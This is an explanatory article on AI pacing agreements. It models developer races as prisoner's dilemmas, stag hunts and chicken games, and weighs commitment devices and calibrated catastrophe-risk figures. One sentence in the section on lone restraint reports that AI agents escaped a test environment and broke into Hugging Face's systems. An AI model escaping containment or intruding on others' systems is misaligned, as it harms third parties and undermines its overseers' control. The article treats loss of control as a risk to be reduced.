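# Pacing agreements in AI development: how reciprocal commitments change the payoffs of restraint

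## Why slowing down alone is costly

A pacing agreement is a mutual commitment by AI developers, or by states, to limit how fast AI capabilities advance. Restraint means developing AI capabilities more slowly than one could, or stopping for a time. Without such an agreement, a developer that shows restraint on its own may lose ground to its rivals, and because they carry on, most of the danger it was worried about remains.

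Only a handful of companies build the most capable ("frontier") models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the American ones, and Chinese companies are not far behind. Their pace has become a public question largely because AI now does much of the work of building AI. By June 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, and Anthropic warned that models might soon be able to build their own successors without meaningful human oversight. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, is highly uncertain how quickly AI would then advance. In the worked example in its *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), developers going at full speed take a year and a half to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually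 every cognitive task. Economists who model the race call this stretch the takeoff period.

### Forms of restraint

A developer's main resource is compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. It can spend compute on serving customers, on research into more capable models, or on safety research. The economist Li Gan stresses in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) that all three draw on the same chips. So a company that cuts back on research can sell the use of the freed chips to customers in the meantime, which makes restraint somewhat cheaper than it sounds.

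The AI Futures Project wrote its proposals as rules for the US government to impose, but a company could adopt most of them by itself. The bluntest proposal is a full pause, in which the company stops improving its best models, including the ones it keeps for internal use. A government could enforce this by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. Even then, a little progress would continue, because companies could generate training data early and store it for later, and engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

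Milder restraint lets research continue on fewer chips, with fewer or smaller training runs. The group suggests that at least 70 percent of compute should go to outside customers and 25 percent to safety research that the company publishes. That leaves 5 percent for making models more capable, compared with the 50 percent Gan assumes for a company at full speed. Modest cuts, however, add little time. In Gan's model, halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent stretches the takeoff period from 18 months to only about 22, because the company's stock of chips keeps doubling every six months and research speed changes less than proportionally with the number of chips used.

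A company can also delay its own use of the models it builds. Under one proposed rule, only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could help with AI research, so the public would probably get new models before the company's own researchers did. The rule would slow research only a little at first, while models are poor research assistants, and more as they improve. Most of the slowing would therefore come late in the takeoff period, when the AI Futures Project most wants it.

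If a government could run it competently, the group's favourite option would be to cap risk and let each company choose its own speed. Outside assessors would estimate each company's hazard, meaning the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet, and the company would have to stay under a ceiling of, say, 1 percent. A monthly hazard of 1 percent adds up to about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe over a year.

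### What a lone developer or state gives up

Most obviously, a company that slows down alone can lose market position. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2026 that a model's revenue had been rising exponentially with its capability. According to a World Economic Forum transcript, he said Anthropic's revenue grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025. If revenue follows capability that closely, a company that freezes its models while competitors improve theirs risks losing most of its future business.

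A company that slows down alone also risks losing its investors' patience. That same month, OpenAI was reportedly seeking more than $50 billion at a valuation of at least $750 billion, and Anthropic more than $10 billion at $350 billion, according to Shakeel Hashim's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* in Transformer. Investors at those valuations are paying for models that do not exist yet. Google can draw on its other businesses through a lean year, but Anthropic and OpenAI have much less to fall back on.

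There is weaker evidence that a company would lose staff by slowing down. Former Anthropic, Google and xAI employees had just raised $480 million for a new company, Humans&, and Jerry Tworek, OpenAI's research vice-president, had left OpenAI complaining of its "more conservative ways". Neither case involves a company that slowed down for safety, but both show how easily ambitious researchers could leave one that did.

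A government that holds back its own companies may hand the lead to a foreign program. How soon that happens depends on diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods to followers, which lets them advance faster than they would through their own research. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, takes two estimates from the AI Futures Project, that the follower is about six months behind and that it would need about twelve months to catch a leader who stopped completely. For both to hold, roughly four-fifths of the follower's progress must initially come from diffusion. Diffusion contributes less as the gap closes, which is why catching up takes longer than the original lead. The AI Futures Project concludes that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and less worth stealing. China would still advance, however, and on these figures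 a leader that halts would lose its lead in about a year.

Companies do sometimes slow down alone. In 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. But a partial pause after an embarrassing breach is a much smaller step than going slower than one's rivals for a year or more. That July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, Fortune (2026) reported. The signatories said no company could slow down alone because of competitive pressure.

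### Why the benefit is shared

A developer that slows down bears the costs above, but everyone shares the benefit, because a catastrophe caused by any developer would harm all developers and the public.

Take three equal companies, as Gan does in the paper on competing labs. If one of them slows, it lowers the hazard from its own work and leaves the hazard from the other two. The safety it does buy protects its rivals' businesses exactly as much as its own. So it bears the whole cost of the delay and collects, as a company, a third of the value. (The public's share does not enter its accounts at all.)

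In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe over the takeoff period is 75 percent if all three companies go at full speed. A common rule, one limit that binds every competitor at once, lowers it to 6 percent when set at the pace that is best for the three jointly. If one company adopts that pace alone, the other two cut research from 50 percent of their compute to 35, and the chance falls to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve. These risk levels are specific to the scenario. The 75 percent is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, while surveys that Gan cites find AI researchers' median estimates of the risk at 5 to 10 percent. The fraction of the reduction that a lone company achieves is steadier, at least within the scenario, staying between 27 and 30 percent whether the company nearly stops or only cuts research to a tenth of its compute.

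Lone restraint could achieve even less than that. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that danger depends only on the most advanced technology anyone has developed, so a second company at nearly the same level adds nothing to it. If two companies are level and one stops, the risk from the other's further progress is then exactly what it would have been anyway. Gan instead assumes that each company adds its own portion of risk. How much a single conscientious developer can accomplish depends a good deal on which assumption is closer to the truth.

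### The two-by-two game

A simple game-theory model compares the private losses and shared benefits of restraint. Two parties, A and B, which may be companies or states, each choose once whether to restrain themselves or advance, without knowing the other's choice. A party's payoff is C if both restrain, T if it alone advances, R if both race, and S if it alone restrains. In an illustrative example, Gan calculates C = 2.5, T = 3.2, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6 from assumed values for survival, control of the technology and development costs.

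| | B restrains | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 2.5 (C), B gets 2.5 (C) | A gets 0.6 (S), B gets 3.2 (T) |
| **A advances** | A gets 3.2 (T), B gets 0.6 (S) | A gets 1.0 (R), B gets 1.0 (R) |

If B holds back, A gets 2.5 by also holding back and 3.2 by advancing. If B advances, A gets 0.6 by holding back and 1.0 by advancing. A therefore does better by advancing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, whose payoffs are identical. Both advance and get 1.0 each, although each would have gotten 2.5 if both had held back.

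Restraint can break down even if neither party is reckless or misinformed. The payoffs already include the risk of catastrophe, and both parties know it, but each ignores the loss it imposes on the other. Starting from mutual restraint, a party that abandons restraint gains 0.7, while the other loses 1.9. When the other then abandons restraint too, it recovers 0.4, while the first loses 2.2. Each move benefits the party that makes it, but together they leave both parties 1.5 worse off.

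An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual racing is an equilibrium because a party that stopped alone would drop from 1.0 to 0.6. Mutual restraint is not, because either party could raise its payoff from 2.5 to 3.2 by racing. If only one party races, the other can raise its payoff from 0.6 to 1.0 by racing too, so that outcome is not an equilibrium either. Mutual racing is therefore the only equilibrium with these payoffs, which means it is stable but not necessarily desirable.

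A game with this ordering, T above C above R above S, is a prisoner's dilemma. In this single round, only the ordering matters. If T were 30 instead of 3.2, both parties would still advance, and both would still be worse off than if they had both restrained. If C were above T, the game would be a stag hunt, in which each party wants to restrain if and only if the other does. If instead S were above R, it would be chicken, in which each party would rather restrain alone than have both race. It is an open question which of these games AI development resembles. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) analyzes a simple version and finds a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on how large the risk is and whether the two parties' risks add together. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that when risk is high enough relative to the profit from advancing, a company prefers to stop if its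 rival stops.

### The Davos exchange

At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company were willing to pause. Hassabis answered "I think so" and added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West is "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reprints the exchange from Robert Wright's newsletter.

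In a separate session, Hassabis and Amodei appeared together. Amodei expected AI to match humans at everything within a year or two, and wished for the five to ten years that Hassabis expected. "Well, you could just slow down," said the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*. Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". When Minton Beddoes closed by suggesting that everyone should hope for slower progress, one of the two guests said "I would prefer that". (The World Economic Forum's machine-made transcript credits Hassabis with the line, Transformer credits Amodei.)

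There are two reasons not to read too much into the executives' statements. Wright remarked that a promise to pause if everyone else does is easy to make when nobody expects everyone else to do it. The statements also fit more than one game. Transformer called the executives' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would like to slow down and none will do so alone, but that describes a stag hunt just as well. Hassabis's answer fits both games, because it only ranks everyone pausing (C) above everyone racing (R). Chang did not ask whether Google DeepMind would rather keep going while the others paused (T) than pause with them, and the answer to that would distinguish the two games. Amodei's worry about enforcement makes most sense if some rival prefers T to C, or if nobody can tell whether it does.

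Hassabis and Amodei say they would welcome a slower pace, but their investors, other companies and the Chinese government might not want mutual restraint. If any of them prefers racing, no amount of inspection will bring it into an agreement.

Two parties who both want mutual restraint can still end up racing if each suspects the other won't keep its promise, because a party that restrains itself alone gets the worst payoff.

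A pause also depends on whether the other parties can detect a breach and respond in time. Suppose a follower starts to advance secretly on the first day of a pause, a move known as a breakout. On Gan's figures, it draws level with the leader after twelve months. A leader that finds out in month five can restart and keep its lead, but month thirteen is too late. Amodei had this difficulty in mind, specifically with China. Amodei argued that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips there, the contest would be between Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and was "very confident" that the two of them could work that out.

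## One-shot models: how a conditional promise changes the payoffs

A conditional promise that works in a stag hunt can be worthless in a prisoner's dilemma. Which game two parties are in depends on how they judge the risks, the prize and the costs, and fairly small changes in those judgements turn one game into another.

### Where the payoffs come from

Gan calculates each of the four payoffs as what a party would have without a catastrophe, multiplied by the chance that none happens, minus what the party spent.

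- C = (1 − p0)(Y + xZ) − d
- T = (1 − p1)(Y + Z) − c
- R = (1 − p2)(Y + xZ) − c
- S = (1 − p1)Y − d

Y is the value a party places on surviving, regardless of who controls the technology. Z is the extra value of controlling it, and x is the share of control each party gets when both advance or both restrain. The probability of catastrophe is p0 if neither party advances, p1 if one does and p2 if both do. Advancing costs c and restraining costs d. If only one party advances, it gets all of Z, while the other gets none and still faces the risk p1.

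Gan's example sets Y = 1, Z = 4, x = 0.5, c = 0.8 and d = 0.2, with risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent. The payoffs are then C = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, T = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2, R = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0, and S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. Gan says that no evidence guides the choice of Y and Z, so the numbers are useful mainly for showing the direction of effects.

Two differences between these payoffs determine each party's best choice. The temptation to advance while the rival holds back is T minus C, which is 0.7 here. Advancing alone gains the other half of the control, worth 1.6 after allowing for risk, but adds 0.3 in expected losses from catastrophe and 0.6 in spending. The exposure of a party that holds back while the rival advances is R minus S, which is 0.4 here. Both differences are positive, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

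### Stag hunt and chicken

Gan studies only the prisoner's dilemma. Changing the risks and leaving everything else alone produces the other games.

| Risk if none, one or both advance | C | T | R | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 40% | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10%, 40%, 40% | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Stag hunt |
| 10%, 20%, 60% | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Chicken |
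| 10%, 40%, 70% | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |

In the stag hunt, one party racing is as dangerous as two, which follows from Fudenberg and Koh's assumption. This makes mutual restraint easier to sustain, because a party that races alone still faces the full danger. With these values, a party no longer gains by racing alone once p1 exceeds 34 percent.

Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria of the stag hunt, so each party has to guess what the other will do. If a party thinks its rival will restrain with probability q, restraining gives it an average payoff of 2.5q + 0.4(1 − q), and advancing gives it 2.2q + 1.0(1 − q). Restraining is better when 0.3q exceeds 0.6(1 − q), or when q is above two-thirds. So two parties who both want mutual restraint will still race if each thinks the other is only 60 percent likely to restrain.

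The threshold is as high as two-thirds because restraining gains a party only 0.3 over racing if its rival restrains, but loses it 0.6 if the rival races. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) illustrates a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond humans at nearly every cognitive task, with payoffs of 10, 2, 1 and 0 for C, T, R and S. With those payoffs, a party should restrain if it thinks the chance of its rival restraining is above one-ninth. If the paper is right about the stakes, an agreement could hold even if each party thought the other would probably race.

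In Chicken, one party will probably restrain, but each hopes it will be the other. Restraint is a party's best choice only if it thinks the rival is at least seven-ninths likely to advance. The promise "I will hold back if you do, and otherwise I will race" is weak in this game, because a party whose rival advanced anyway would get 0.6 by holding back and only 0.4 by carrying out the threat. The same problem appears in Gan's simulations, where a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. At that risk, a leader that caught its rival cheating would prefer to keep waiting, and the rival, knowing this, has less to fear from cheating.

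### Binding promises

In a prisoner's dilemma, an ordinary promise to restrain does not change the payoffs, so the party that made it still gains 0.7 by breaking it. But if A can bind itself to restrain if B restrains and to race if B races, B can no longer get 3.2 by racing while A restrains. B gets 2.5 by restraining and 1.0 by racing, so it restrains.

The same happens if both parties must sign before anything takes effect. A party that signs gets 2.5 if the other signs and 1.0 if the other refuses, and a party that refuses gets 1.0 either way, so signing never leaves a party worse off than refusing. The binding condition removes the two lopsided outcomes, T and S, and leaves only mutual restraint and a race. Both parties prefer mutual restraint.

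The hard part is making the promise bind. Katzke and Futerman consider a public pledge a fairly weak device, since a state that breaks it loses only some credibility, and they doubt that any realistic commitment could change a state's payoffs when its survival is at stake. They put more hope in inspection, which leaves the payoffs unchanged but raises each side's confidence that the other is holding back. In a stag hunt, that confidence is enough to sustain restraint, provided the inspections work. In a prisoner's dilemma, a party certain of its rival's restraint would still want to advance, so inspection has to come with a response or a penalty when a party breaks its promise.

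**Matching.** With more than two parties, an agreement has to specify how much restraint each one owes. A matching rule sets everyone's restraint at the lowest level anyone pledges. Suppose there are three companies, and one company's restraint takes 1 from its own payoff and adds 0.5 to the payoff of each of the three. A company that restrains alone ends up 0.5 worse off. If all three restrain, each loses 1 and gains 1.5, so each ends up 0.5 better off.

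Without the rule, each company would like to leave the restraint to the other two and collect 1.0 for free. With it, a company that pledges nothing releases the others as well. A high pledge is therefore safe, because it never commits a company to more than its rivals have accepted. (Whether people actually pledge high under such a rule is a matter for experiments.)

The drawback is that the least willing company sets the level of restraint for everyone. If restraint costs one of the three companies 2 instead of 1, that company loses 0.5 from common restraint, so it pledges nothing and the agreement produces no restraint. The other two could fix this by each paying it 0.3, which would leave it 0.1 ahead and each of them 0.2 ahead. Such a payment is conceivable between companies or friendly states, but the United States and China paying each other to slow down is harder to picture.

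**Thresholds.** A threshold promise takes effect only when enough others have signed. With the same three companies and a threshold of three, a company can sign early at no risk because it owes nothing until all three have signed. If the other two have signed, the last company gets a payoff of 0.5 for signing and 0 for refusing.

If the threshold is lowered to two, the first two companies to sign each give up 1 and get back 1.0, so they break even, while the third collects 1.0 without restraining. It would get only 0.5 by joining, so it stays out. A lower threshold makes it easier for an agreement to start but gives the remaining parties a reason not to join. Requiring everyone to join gives each party a veto. Hassabis in effect set the threshold at everyone when he said at Davos that a pause was no use unless the whole world agreed.

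**Deposits.** Each party could also hand over a deposit, something valuable that it forfeits if it breaks the agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a party gains 0.7 by breaking the agreement, so the deposit must exceed 0.7 if inspectors are certain to catch a breach. If they catch only half of breaches, the deposit must exceed 1.4, because a cheat expects to lose half of it. At a detection rate of 28 percent, the deposit must exceed 2.5, which is as much as the whole agreement is worth to a party. These figures assume that the deposit is the only penalty and that a cheat who gets caught keeps what it gained.

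A large deposit can deter a party from advancing even after its rival has broken the agreement. Suppose the deposit is 1, inspectors catch every breach, and any party that advances forfeits its deposit, whatever the reason. Once its rival has advanced, a party gets 0.6 by continuing to restrain and 1.0 − 1 = 0 by advancing in response. It therefore continues to restrain, so a rival willing to lose its own deposit can advance without provoking a response. An agreement can avoid this by returning the deposit to any party whose rival cheated first, though that gives both sides a reason to accuse each other.

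*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that there are few concrete proposals for penalties strong enough to stop a major power from racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best humans in every cognitive domain. The paper suggests severe economic sanctions as a baseline. Sanctions work like a deposit, except that nobody has to hand anything over in advance, so they are easier to agree to but less certain to be imposed.

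### Making the prize smaller

Most of the temptation to advance alone comes from the chance to take the other side's half of the control. Suppose the parties agree that whoever gets ahead alone must hand a quarter of the control to the one that held back. In Gan's formulas, the payoff for advancing alone (T) falls from 3.2 to 2.4, and the payoff for restraining alone (S) rises from 0.6 to 1.4. Restraining now beats advancing whether the rival restrains (2.5 against 2.4) or advances (1.4 against 1.0). Transferring a fairly modest share of the control therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game where each party restrains without needing to trust the other.

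Companies impose risk on each other and also compete for a commercial prize. In Gan's model of three competing labs, the contest for that prize accounts for a large part of the danger. Removing the contest closes over 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between a race and a common rule if the risk at full speed is 75 percent, and 69 percent if it is 25 percent. These figures somewhat overstate the effect of prize-sharing because they come from removing the contest first. When Gan averages over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap in the first case and 44 percent in the second.

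States can't easily share a military advantage, but they might promise not to use one. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made that easy. They call this policy restraint, though it concerns how a country uses its lead, not how fast it develops AI. Their aim is to keep a rival from starting a war out of fear, but the same assurance would also make it less frightening for the rival to slow its AI development. If a party believed the promise, and this raised S from 0.4 to 0.9 in the stag hunt above and changed nothing else, it would need to think its rival only 25 percent likely to restrain, instead of 67 percent, for restraint to be its better choice.

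Getting a rival to believe the promise is the hard part, and Patell and Guest give two reasons. A country can stake its reputation on the promise, for instance by making it in public, but it might gain far more from dominating everyone than it would lose in reputation. And the people in charge can change, or change their minds once they have that much power, so even a sincere promise today is weak evidence of what a later government will do.

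The alternative is an action that makes domination difficult or impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. Some of the mechanisms they consider depend on technology that does not exist yet. They are more hopeful about the ordinary case, where rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible or whether the United States will get one, because rivals that are only somewhat worried need less reassurance.

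### Racing by cutting safety

A developer can also go faster by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winning team's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

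A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus e if another team builds a working AI, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it doesn't care who wins. A large μ means that ability mostly decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

When μ is 2, the range of ability is twice the most a team can gain by abandoning safety, and the model's formulas give the following risks of disaster.

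| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More rivals make the race more dangerous. Each team is less likely to win at any given level of safety, and its own recklessness matters only if it wins, so it risks less by cutting precautions. Enmity between teams also raises the danger because it makes losing worse.

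More information can increase the risk. A team that knows nothing about its own ability can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning safely, so it cuts corners. And if everyone knows everything, a leader with a close rival has to cut safety until the rival no longer finds it worth competing. In the two-team race with full enmity, full information raises the risk from zero to 42 percent.

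There are exceptions. If each team knows only its own ability, and ability matters a lot, then adding teams can lower the risk, because the winner of a large field is likely to be strong enough to take precautions and still win. When enmity and μ are both low, public information can be safer than private.

In the model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, let luck affect the outcome instead. They define a race's decisiveness as how reliably a small lead produces a win. A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly increases the chance of winning. When everyone's capabilities are revealed, some states discover that they are far apart and compete less intensely, while others discover that they are close and cut safety drastically. The added danger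 from close races outweighs the benefit only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise, it is safer for all states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

The historical cases illustrate the model without really testing it. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, partly because Khrushchev boasted about production, and the United States built up quickly. By 1961 the United States had learned that the Soviets had only 4 missiles to its own 40. Open information would probably have slowed that race. After the launch of Sputnik, on the other hand, the United States learned that a rival it had underestimated was slightly ahead, and it sped up.

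Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster. Each state's own precautions then protect it less, so it takes fewer of them. At full enmity, if the winner and the loser contribute equally to the danger and no state knows its own capability, states can choose half as much safety as they would if only the winner could cause a disaster.

These results concern information about capability in a race that nobody has agreed to limit, so they are not a direct argument against the openness that a pacing agreement needs. A party to an agreement mainly needs to know whether the others are complying. But inspections designed to check compliance will often reveal something about capability as well. If the agreement then collapses, two parties who have learned that they are closely matched may race harder than if they had not known. Armstrong and colleagues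 also warn that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach.

### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that selfish states could prefer a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, two states, one possibly ahead, each choose to race or pause. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the technology, a figure they base on surveys of experts. Pausing carries no such risk. A safe win is worth 1, and they ask how bad losing control has to be, on that scale, before a state would rather pause.

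Their formulas give two thresholds for evenly matched states when the winner takes everything and both are fairly sure how to build the technology. If the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each will pause if the other does, which is a stag hunt. Above 8.9 times, a state pauses even if its rival races.

Both thresholds fall if the loser of the race keeps part of the prize, to 0.8 and 5.9 if it keeps 30 percent. They also fall when the states are less sure what it takes to build superintelligence. Doubling the model's measure of that uncertainty lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2.

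Suppose that in an uneven race, one state has an 88 percent chance of winning if both make the same choice, and that losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The leader then pauses whatever its rival does, since it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The laggard races because recklessness gives it its only real chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this case subversion. To get an agreement, the leader has to offer the laggard something more than its own willingness to slow down.

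Under the model's "moratorium", both states pause, but one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely and wins the prize. This is closer to a careful race than to a ban. A state that had to give up the prize for decades might weigh its options differently.

The paper also argues that governments are coming to see losing control as a worse outcome than they once did. It cites open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that several governments then founded. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not that any government thinks losing control would be 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. The paper itself says that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

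### Whether racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that the case for racing undermines itself. People who want the United States to race usually say that superintelligence would give whoever builds it first a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this, but argue that the same advantage would make racing dangerous. A rival that expected to be unable to defend itself would have reason to attack the project before it finished. An advantage that large would probably require AI to improve very suddenly, which is when people are most likely to lose control of it. And the few people in charge of such a system would have the same advantage over their own country, so the United States could lose its democracy even if it won the race. If all this is right, a state that understands the situation prefers mutual restraint to advancing alone, and the game is a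 stag hunt.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same game in three steps. They begin with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind, where C = 3, T = 4, R = 2 and S = 0. They lower R to 1 because racing raises the risk of catastrophe. They lower T to 3 because a lead might not give lasting dominance, since rivals can steal or copy models, or sabotage data centres. They raise C to 5 because cooperation reduces risk and brings other benefits.

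The game becomes a stag hunt only at the last step, which raises the value of cooperation. Before that, C and T are both 3, so a state whose rival restrains is indifferent between restraining and racing, and a state whose rival races does better by racing. They ask readers not to rely much on the numbers beyond their order, but the order is in dispute. They also take no position on whether a state should race if its rival is certain to. They think no rival is certain to race, and that a state that races makes its rival more likely to follow.

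A party can accept this logic but disagree about the inputs. Suppose a government or company thinks the risks are 2, 4 and 5 percent instead of 10, 20 and 40. With Gan's other values, it gets 2.74 from mutual restraint and 4.0 from advancing alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the temptation to advance alone is 1.26 instead of 0.7. The party also gains less from an agreement, 0.69 instead of 1.5, and 0.6 of the 0.69 is money saved on development. If it considers that spending worthwhile, it has little reason to want an agreement.

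A party that thinks the prize is enormous is also hard to persuade. If Z rises from 4 to 10, the risk of advancing alone has to pass 45 percent, instead of 34, before the temptation disappears. But with the 10 percent risk under mutual restraint and an equal split of control, no prize is large enough to tempt a party that thinks advancing alone is more than 55 percent likely to end in catastrophe.

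Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a sensible state races. The United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it builds. To change that decision, an agreement would only have to reduce the chance that China goes ahead to below 10 percent, not to zero.

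One party with a low estimate of the risk is enough to start a race. Suppose A thinks that advancing alone carries a 40 percent risk, which puts it in the stag hunt, while B thinks the risk is 20 percent, which puts it in the prisoner's dilemma. B advances whatever A does. A would restrain if B did, but B won't, so A advances too. Convincing A that racing is dangerous wouldn't help, because A already believes it. Even by B's estimates, each party would get 2.5 from mutual restraint and 1.0 from the race, so B has reason to sign an agreement that binds them both, but it can't be relied on to keep a non-binding one.

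## Calibrated models of competing companies

In the two-by-two games, each party chooses only whether to race, and the example payoffs rest on guesses about the value of survival and control. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan lets companies choose how fast to go and works out the consequences in a scenario of how AI might develop. At the start of the takeoff period, each of three equal companies decides what share of its compute to put into capability research, and that share stays fixed until the period ends.

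### How the model works

Capability rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at its end. Progress speeds up because compute doubles every six months and better models are better at research. By the end, the same chips produce progress ten times as fast as at the start. A company that puts half its compute into research takes about 15 months to reach 0.5 and three more to reach 1. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the danger comes in those last three months.

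Half of the danger at full speed comes from having capable models in use, and builds up every month. The other half comes from training stronger models, and builds up with each gain in capability, however slowly the gain comes. Safety research reduces both, and a year of it at the usual rate, with 5 percent of compute, cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36 percent of what it would have been. So a company that slows down knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but also spends longer there.

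A catastrophe at any company leaves all three with nothing. Otherwise each ends up with a business worth 1, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth 3. Arriving early helps a company win the prize but doesn't guarantee it. With a one-year lead over two level rivals, its chance is 55 percent instead of a third. A company's payoff is

e^(−H) × e^(−0.0025T) × (1 + 3p)

where p is its chance of winning the prize and T is the number of months it takes to finish. H is the cumulative hazard, meaning the monthly hazards from all three companies added up over the takeoff period, and e^(−H) is the chance that no catastrophe happens. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to an H of about 1.39. The middle factor takes 0.25 percent off the payoff for each month of waiting.

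### What a month of delay has to buy

Suppose one of three evenly matched companies considers arriving a month earlier. If all goes well, it expects a payoff of 2, with 1 from its business and 1 from a one-in-three chance at a prize worth 3. Arriving earlier raises its chance of the prize from 33.3 to about 35 percent, which adds 0.05, or 2.5 percent of that payoff. It also avoids losing 0.25 percent by waiting, so its total gain is 2.75 percent before counting the danger.

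Let V be the amount by which cumulative hazard would rise if all three companies arrived a month earlier. If only one does, the hazard rises by a third of V. Each rise of 0.01 in cumulative hazard lowers a company's payoff by about 1 percent, so the company keeps speeding up until a third of V equals 0.0275. V is then 0.0825, which Gan rounds to 0.083. A racing company therefore accepts another month of delay only if the same delay by all three would cut cumulative hazard by at least 0.083.

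Under a common rule, all three companies slow down together, so speed no longer helps any of them win the prize, and they jointly bear all of the hazard. The best rule for the group keeps slowing everyone until one more month of delay would cut the hazard by only 0.25 percent. A racing company would delay another month only if doing so cut the hazard by at least 33 times as much.

Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of the 8.3 percent. Another 0.50 arises because a company ignores the two-thirds of the hazard that falls on its rivals, so it needs three times the reduction to make a month's wait worthwhile. The contest accounts for the remaining 7.5, which is the 2.5 percent calculated above, tripled for the same reason.

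Because the two forces multiply, neither produces much of a race by itself. If speed did not affect the prize, the companies would put 0.33 percent of their compute into research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 12 percent. If they still competed for the prize but each fully counted the hazard it added, they would put in 3.1 percent, and the chance would be 33 percent. With both forces present, they put in 50 percent, and the chance is 75 percent. Removing the contest first therefore closes over 90 percent of the gap in risk, but removing it once each company already counts its full hazard closes only 39 percent of that gap.

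Gan derives the 7.5 from an assumption, though, rather than from observation. Gan assumes that racing companies put half their compute into research, calculates that V is 8.3 percent at that speed, and then sets the contest's strength so that companies stop at exactly that speed. Gan acknowledges that the contest's large share of the requirement follows mostly from the assumed 50 percent.

### The race and the common rule

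| | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Research continues even at a 0.06 percent share of compute, because compute keeps doubling. After 69 months a company has about 2,900 times as many chips as it started with, and 0.06 percent of those is more than its entire original stock. This requires companies to keep doubling their compute for nearly six years while their AI systems improve very slowly. Investors might not fund that, and the calibrated model doesn't include them.

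Most of the benefit comes from a long delay. If foreign rivals limit the delay to 12 months, the best common rule still leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

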